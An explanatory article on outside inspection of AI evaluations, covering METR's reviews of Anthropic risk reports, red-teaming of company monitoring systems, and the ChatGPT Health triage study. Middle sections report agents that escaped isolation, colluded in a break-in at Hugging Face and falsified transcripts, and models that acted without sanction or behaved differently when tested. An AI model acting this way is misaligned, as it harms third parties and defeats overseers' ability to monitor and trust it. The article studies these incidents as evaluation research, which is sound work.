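# External inspection and practitioner validation of AI evaluation in high-stakes domains

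## What does it mean to inspect an AI evaluation from outside?

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a system, and hospitals, law firms and ministries may rely on them when deciding whether to use it. In an external inspection, people independent of the developer examine the evaluation's materials, methods, results and setting. In practitioner validation, people who do the relevant work professionally, such as physicians, lawyers or defence analysts, decide what counts as a good output and whether the system's outputs meet that standard.

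Neither practice has settled rules yet. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to one common kind of test for comment. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### The parts of a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot can tell people when to go to hospital. It writes 100 short descriptions of patients, such as a 58-year-old man whose chest has felt tight for two hours. Three physicians read the descriptions and agree on the right letter for each: A for the emergency department now, B for a doctor within a few days, C for care at home. The company gives the chatbot each description and asks it to reply with one of the three letters. A second AI model compares the chatbot's replies with the physicians' letters, and 83 match.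 The company announces that its chatbot gives safe advice on when to seek care.

Even this small test has eight parts. The system version is the chatbot the company ran, including its settings. The test items are the 100 descriptions. The prompt is the full text the chatbot receives each time, and the required answer format is a single letter. The reference labels are the physicians' letters, which the evaluation treats as the correct answers. The grader is the second AI model, called an automated grader because it is an AI model that scores another model's outputs. The score is 83 out of 100. The claim is the company's sentence about safe advice. If the company had asked for a paragraph of advice instead of a letter, the grader would have needed a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", and the criteria are often weighted.

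Any of these parts can be wrong even when the others are right. The company may test one version of the system and sell another. Different providers may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The test items may be textbook cases that the chatbot has seen in training, a problem called contamination, in which case the score partly measures memory. Evaluators usually guard against this with a held-out set of test items, which they keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a trade-press report, describes a US government programme that uses this method, starting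 with models that handle images as well as text.

People who rerun a developer's test may find that the model's answers shift with small changes to the prompt's wording that the developer never tried. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, notes this in its report on third-party assessment. The answer format can also distort results. A chatbot that must reply with one letter cannot ask whether the pain spreads to the arm, as a nurse might do first. A chatbot that replies "A, and call an ambulance" may lose the point because the grader expected only the letter.

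Reference labels can be unreliable because physicians disagree about borderline patients. Evaluators report how far raters agree beyond chance with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Labels also go out of date. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada. Medical guidelines also change, and they differ between countries. The grader can then misclassify replies in one consistent direction. ISED mentions a grader model that miscounts how often a system refuses to answer, an error that human reviewers can catch by spot-checking the replies.

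One worry about the score is that it depends partly on chance. In ISED's example with the same figures, a system that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. A rival that scores 87 may be no better. Another worry is that an average can hide how serious the mistakes are. If ten of the 100 descriptions are emergencies, the chatbot could send all ten patients home, make seven milder mistakes elsewhere, and still score 83.

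The claim that a system gives "safe advice" is much broader than the claim that it "matched three physicians on 83 written descriptions". Evaluators ask about construct validity, whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity, whether the result carries over from test conditions to real ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the central question for any system in use is which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, and that readers should ask this before they ask about the number.

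Published results rarely make outside inspection easy. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to reporting an evaluation as only a model, a test name and a score. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test. The figure is actually accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the test, within one firm's composite of several tests.

An outsider who doubts the company's announcement can inspect the model or the evaluation. To inspect the model, she can give the chatbot patient descriptions of her own, but this won't reveal whether the grader miscounted. To inspect the evaluation, she can ask for the 100 descriptions, the prompt, the physicians' letters and the grader's record, then check whether 83 was the right count and whether it supports the claim. The chatbot could be good even if the evaluation is flawed, and the test files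 won't show how it handles a frightened person who leaves out the important symptom.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four useful terms. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, so recounting the 83 is verification. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Assessment means either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party assures others that the stated information is accurate, that the developer meets the relevant standards, or both.

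### Who evaluates, and who decides

In a first-party evaluation, the developer evaluates its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the developer picks a contractor to do it. In a third-party evaluation, someone independent of the developer does it.

In practice, "third-party" is used more loosely than these definitions allow. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessors whom developers engage "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer decide when assessors are brought in and how deeply they assess. The Forum also lists independent judgment as a mark of a good assessment, and some of these assessors may well have it. But calling an assessor "third-party" does not establish that independence, and under the stricter definitions a fair number of "third-party" engagements could be second-party.

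An evaluator is independent to the extent that she controls the scope of the work (which systems and which questions), the method, the interpretation of the results, and their publication. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation in nearly these terms, as evaluation in which people exercise their own judgement on method and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence. It covers influence from the developer and from whoever supplies the computing power, model access or funding. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) places independence on a scale from low to high, based on whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the inquiry covers, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings others can see.

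In practice, an evaluation is usually external in some respects but not others. In the hospital test, an outside physician might write her own patient descriptions and decide how to score the replies, but have to use the version the company gives her and get its permission to publish. She would control the method and interpretation but not the scope or publication, and a reader who saw only her favourable findings would have no way of knowing about the others.

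Contracts determine much of what outsiders can inspect and publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give outsiders non-public information typically do so on bespoke terms that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Sometimes the contract prohibits inspection altogether. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction, which may have been boilerplate.

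Adan and colleagues add two practical conditions to formal freedom: the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and must be able to continue the work over time. Someone who designs excellent test items but depends on another institution to run the model takes part in the evaluation without having authority over it. Access ranges from using a public chatbot to conducting an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. One type of institution proposed for such work is the independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed or designated outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements.

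### Three jobs for an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment by purpose, into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own evaluation. An outsider can rerun it, which requires a near-identical model version and detailed records, including the exact prompts and rubrics. She can also review the method without running anything, to judge whether the test measures what it should, or check the whole argument from results to conclusion for places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. These approaches catch different faults. For example, a review of the hospital test on paper could show that it contains too few emergencies, but discovering that the grader dropped every reply longer than one letter would require rerunning the test or looking at the raw replies.

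Robustness means testing the same claim with a different method that the outsider chooses. She might hire actors to describe symptoms in their own words, or try to talk the chatbot into giving bad advice (adversarial testing). If her results agree with the company's, they support the claim more strongly than repeating the original test could. If they disagree, she has found a problem but may not know its source, because either test could be at fault.

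Supplementation means supplying expertise or labour that the developer lacks, as when a company without physicians hires some to write the patient descriptions. This can improve the test a great deal, but it does not check the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about building tests for the developer. Confirmation and robustness testing require independence, but supplementation does not. The Forum nevertheless accepts that sufficiently independent staff inside the company may carry out open-ended robustness testing. They may do it well, but by the definitions above it remains first-party evaluation.

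### What practitioners add

A competent general tester can find a miscounted score or a sample that is too small. But without experience of triage, she cannot tell whether B would also have been acceptable for patient 41, or whether the description omits the fact that any triage nurse would base the decision on. For the same reason, she cannot easily rank the 17 errors by how much harm they would do.

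The same is true outside medicine. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test for biological-weapons risk that asks about pathogens. A specialist is needed to judge whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Another example is the "capture the flag" exercise, a staged hacking contest that may measure real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Practitioners can also foresee uses that developers did not. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly once people use them in settings nobody considered during development, and that outside experts bring a wider range of subject knowledge to the search.

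Practitioner validation can happen at almost any stage of an evaluation. Practitioners may write the test items, set the reference labels, draft the rubric, check the automated grader's decisions, or judge whether the final claim makes sense. Their involvement does not by itself make the evaluation independent, because a physician who validates it may be on the developer's payroll. An outside inspector may also be someone who does not practice in the field, such as a university statistician.

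### High stakes, sensitive uses and the evaluation boundary

A high-stakes domain is a field in which a wrong output can cause severe or irreversible harm. Governments define the category differently. Ho and colleagues recount that US federal guidance in 2024 singled out AI whose outputs serve as a main basis for decisions affecting people's safety or important personal interests, such as their eligibility for benefits, their immigration status, or whether the police act against them. Guidance in 2025 replaced those categories with a single class of "high-impact AI". The 2024 guidance classified AI by the decision its output informed, not by the model, so a chatbot that sorts patients would not need a panel of physicians to review the birthday greetings it also writes.

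An application is sensitive if testing it properly requires information that nobody can safely make public, such as classified material or hazardous knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator may need detailed questions and answers about building one. ISED advises such evaluators to withhold the dataset's contents and instead explain how they created and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that for classified work, the developer itself may also lack the data or the expertise. High-stakes applications are often sensitive, but not always. The hospital test is high-stakes, but its patients are invented and contain no secrets, so the main reason to withhold them is to prevent contamination.

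In any domain, a finding applies only to a particular system version, use, group of users and set of conditions, which together form its evaluation boundary. The hospital test has a narrow boundary. It covers one version of the chatbot, answering once, in one letter, about patients whom someone else has described in tidy prose. It does not cover, for example, a parent typing on a phone in the middle of the night.

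Evaluators can at least write down the limits within which their findings should hold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for each study to state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation to which its findings should apply, and what further evidence would extend them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) goes further and calls for evaluators to record the object, population, conditions, outcome and period both for what they tested and for what they want to draw conclusions about. In legal work, that means keeping a generated draft, a lawyer's review of it and the final memo separate, since evidence about the draft does not by itself support conclusions about the memo. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, makes a similar demand in the first item on its list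 of audit questions, which is whether the system is fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual context of deployment.

Boundaries also change over time. Companies change the model, the surrounding software and the default instructions, often without a sign visible to users. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that every finding come with explicit conditions for its validity and expire automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

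## Why is a developer's own evaluation not enough?

Suppose the company with the triage chatbot states the limits of its evaluation, prints the confidence interval beside the 83, and claims only what it measured. A hospital would still have good reason to want an outsider to check the evaluation, even if everyone at the company is honest.

### The conflict of interest

A high score helps a developer sell its chatbot, and a low one may delay the release. The developer's staff also make dozens of small decisions that affect the score, such as whether to count the answer "A, and call an ambulance" as correct, or whether a software fault caused a disappointing run. Most of these decisions could reasonably go either way. But people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike than in results they like, so the corrections will tend to push the score up even if each one is right.

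The company also chooses what to test and what to report. Suppose it writes five sets of 100 descriptions, all equally hard, and the chatbot's true success rate is 83%. Chance alone gives each set's score a standard deviation of nearly four points, so the best of the five scores will be about 87 on average. If the company publishes only that set, its announcement can be accurate and still lead readers to overestimate the success rate by about four points. An outsider who sees only the published set couldn't detect this by recounting the results.

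A developer's tests can miss faults that nobody at the company thought of. If the designers never imagined a patient who leaves out the important symptom, they probably left her out of both the training and the test. Hiring more people who think the same way won't help much. Models may also behave differently for the developer's own staff. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. A developer whose staff test a model under their own names may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

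Users can't easily make up for any of this. The hospital doesn't have the test files, and it will be slow to discover rare errors through its own use. If the chatbot wrongly sends home one emergency patient in 200, a hospital that uses it for 100 emergencies has about a 61% chance of seeing no such error. For the most advanced models, the claims may also be too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove.

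These are reasons to expect errors in developers' conclusions, more often in the developer's favor than against it, but they don't show that the conclusions are wrong. Since 2025, outsiders have looked inside a few developers' evaluations, so there is now some evidence on whether they contain such errors.

### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reasons

Much of that evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports, usually with access to unpublished material. It has tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions but to find the arguments for them weaker than Anthropic did.

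A review from May 2026 shows the pattern most clearly. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that a reader can catch only by seeing the individual answers. And its argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

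METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). This is roughly the risk that a model doing important work pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models'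 limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

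Even when both sides agree that the risk is low, their reasons matter because they affect how long that will stay true. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, a somewhat more capable model may be safe behind the same safeguards. If it is low because the model can't yet do much harm, the next model could change that even if no one makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on limited capability. It begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The dispute is over how much the company's other arguments add.

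### Just under two, or roughly two?

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

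Both phrases are true of 1.97. But a reader of the public version would probably have pictured something like 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic itself thought two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

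METR also made its own estimate, published in November and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

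The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On that measure, METR found that growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. So METR did not settle the figure in eleven weeks of access, and it still relied partly on the developer's own measure.

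METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't go much further than METR's summary. The stated purpose was to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. A second outsider who saw the same evidence might reach a different view.

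METR had been less troubled by the redactions in a pilot risk report from Anthropic that it reviewed the year before, which it found justified on balance (METR, 2025). Anthropic may have been equally justified in November. Data about the pace of research is valuable to competitors, and the company's stated reason is plausible. Either way, the public has an opinion from a reviewer with less to gain than Anthropic, but little chance to check that opinion.

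### What outsiders found inside the companies

A risk report can describe a monitoring system without showing how well it withstands attack. In March 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (attacking with permission, to find weaknesses) part of the company's monitoring and security systems. These systems watch AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR (2026) reported that Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which had been patched by the time of the report. None severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

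In October METR announced the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities.

The exercise at Anthropic shows that the company's own testing had left real faults to find, but that its main argument still held after they were found. The results support only limited conclusions, because a skilled person who attacks most complicated software for three weeks will find some faults, and nobody gave a group of company employees the same time and instructions for comparison.

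The investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 concerned a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI later brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days in total.

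*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas news coverage had described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that the investigators examined, which is a problem for any evaluator, inside or outside the developer, who relies on such records.

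OpenAI published its own report on the incident, based partly on the investigation. The blogger thezvi (2026) read both reports for *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what outsiders already knew and left most of the important open questions unanswered, especially about decision-making and safety culture. He thought the outside report revealed far more about what the agents had done. This is one reader's judgement, and the outside report didn't cover OpenAI's decision-making either.

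OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and began by giving the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators' questions about the data led OpenAI to invite them back twice and share a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators expanded and revised their report considerably as a result. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant the original selection to mislead, but it still shaped what the investigators could see.

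Wijk and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training were all outside the investigation's scope. Because there was far too much text for them to read, they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but could not rule them out.

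An outside review can help before it starts, because preparing for it can lead a developer to find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, the outside reviewer, and discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

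Outsiders can also disagree with a developer about what a result means. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested in further studies, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have been better at noticing a test. These explanations imply very different behaviour in real use, and a reader of only one side's account could easily have missed that the question was open.

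### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The largest study of this question, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced AI models. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

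Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

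The 86% of findings counted as having no response include any that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the outsider. For example, METR announced the patches that followed the March exercise at Anthropic, so they would not count as a response unless Anthropic also documented and attributed them itself. Similarly, METR's May review came in two versions, and the later one covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much, and fixes that outsiders cannot see give a hospital or ministry little help in deciding whether to trust a model.

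The study's first-listed author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper in favour of giving outsiders more access. Outside researchers have positions to defend too, though this doesn't discredit the counts.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody knows a system as well as the people who built it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, and running fixed tests and adversarial audits. It also explains where each method falls short. An outsider who arrives when the model is finished sees little of this, and a visiting team would be unlikely to search 481 million transcripts. Developers also sometimes report bad news about themselves. For example, ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed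 an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier.

The record supports the claim that developers know their systems best, but it gives less support to the idea that they should therefore be the judges. METR and Anthropic disagreed in May over how to interpret a survey, and in October over how much the safeguards contributed. In both cases METR was working largely from material that Anthropic had supplied. Anthropic's knowledge of its system did not prevent it from making a weak argument about it, and Anthropic had overlooked the eleven-month gap even though it knew its safeguards best. If developers hold the best evidence, that is a reason to show more of it to outsiders.

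Critics also complain that outside testing is often shallow or late, and the record mostly supports them. Charnock and colleagues observe that most outside evaluators of advanced AI have tested models through an external interface, without seeing the systems around them. The reviewers themselves described the October review as "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The review appeared more than nine weeks after the public version, and its conclusion concerned the models of July. The investigators at OpenAI arrived after the break-in. Outside tests can also cause damage. The UK institute deliberately left internet access on during its test of Mythos 5, which was its standard practice at the time. It has since stopped doing so.

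A late review can still be useful if the developer plans to reuse the same argument for its next model, but it can't protect anyone from the model that is already running. The evidence is also skewed, because METR can only describe companies that give it access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies that refuse access may have weaker evaluations than these four, or they may refuse only for legal reasons, and there is no good way to find out.

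The most worrying objection to outside evaluation is that it can make people feel safer than they should. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them.

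METR's published work seems independent of the companies it reviews. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, when Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing. METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models, which came to about $400,000 at OpenAI. But a reviewer can feel pressure even when no one vetoes its work. Wijk and colleagues write that, while drafting their report, they were aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

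Summaries of the reviews can also be falsely reassuring. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate, but it is much more reassuring than METR's actual view, which was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. To address this, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. She was one of the investigators at OpenAI and thinks they came fairly close to doing this there, but METR was unable to in November.

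SE Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with their permission, and it could recommend changes but not require them. An accountant who finds a serious problem can often count on a regulator to take it seriously, but in the Belfer Center's sample, governments took binding action in one of 211 cases.

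## What must be open for an outsider to check a result?

METR's reviewers relied on material the public could not see, so readers had to trust METR much as they would otherwise have had to trust the developer. In medicine, one group of outside testers published nearly everything behind its result, and a second group reused that material and interpreted the result differently. Most of their disagreements trace back to a particular item the first group released, so the dispute helps show what outsiders need to check a result.

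### The triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing whether it could tell users how urgently they needed care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their main finding was that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

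The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 cases. The team ran each case in 16 variants, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had given the patient false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

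Every prompt ended with the same instructions, which told the chatbot to give a short explanation, one letter and a confidence score. A meant staying at home, B meant seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C meant seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency room now. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

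Ramaswamy collected medical guidelines for each scenario. Ramaswamy and two other physicians then independently chose the correct letters. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more raters, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted a single letter as correct for half of the cases and two neighbouring letters for the other half. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), calls them "three independent physicians". They were independent of OpenAI, but all three co-wrote the study.

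OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson said the company had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In another statement, to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told the same outlet that people would realistically use the tool for such decisions whatever its maker intended, and that testing should find where it fails.

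### Where the 52% came from

The 52% is based on 64 of the 960 responses. Only four of the 60 cases were emergencies with a single correct letter, and those four described two patients. One was having an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each patient appeared in two cases, one with measurements and one without, and each case had 16 variants. In 33 of the 64 responses, the chatbot answered C instead of D.

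The supplementary tables by Ramaswamy and colleagues break these errors down by case. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32, so the 52% is an average of 88% and 16%. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no errors in 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would give an error rate of 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the six conditions are not a random sample of the emergencies that people describe to chatbots.

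The paper's first draft did not make clear how few emergencies it included. According to the journal's peer review file, a reviewer worked out from a figure that there seemed to be only four emergency cases and asked the authors to state the number. The reviewer also had to ask how well the three physicians agreed. The authors supplied both numbers and added the textbook emergencies. In the second round, the reviewer pointed out that the variants had mostly left the answers unchanged, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

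Journalists had these details when the paper came out but did not always use them. Healthcare Brew wrote that the chatbot "didn't tell patients experiencing diabetic ketoacidosis" to go to the hospital, although it had told them to go in 27 of 32 responses.

### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much of the error rate came from the way the test asked for an answer. They gave the 60 released cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied both the message, using either the original prompt or a rewrite in a patient's voice that kept the same facts, and the answer format, asking for either a letter or free text. A physician on the team checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. Two AI models acted as graders and turned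 each free-text answer into a letter.

| Message | Answer | Matched the released labels | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Explanation, letter and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Original prompt without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

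The models answered each case twice in every format except the third, which they answered once. On the cases in that single run, the original prompt scored 81.4%, so removing the answer instructions lowered the overall score by less than a percentage point. The largest gap, nearly six percentage points, is between the two rows that share the same patient-style message. The smaller differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest, because the main statistical tests did not account for all six models answering the same few scenarios.

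The format mattered much more on the four emergency cases. The error rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. The graders had marked all the incorrect free-text answers as C.

For the diabetic patient without measurements, the models typically said this looked like ketoacidosis. They told him to check his glucose and ketones immediately, to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often recorded this advice as C. When the models had to give one letter, they chose D all 12 times.

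Requiring a letter may have changed the models' advice as well as the score, because they wrote a new answer for each format and nobody scored the same answer in two ways. The results therefore don't show that the grading alone hid correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make this point themselves.

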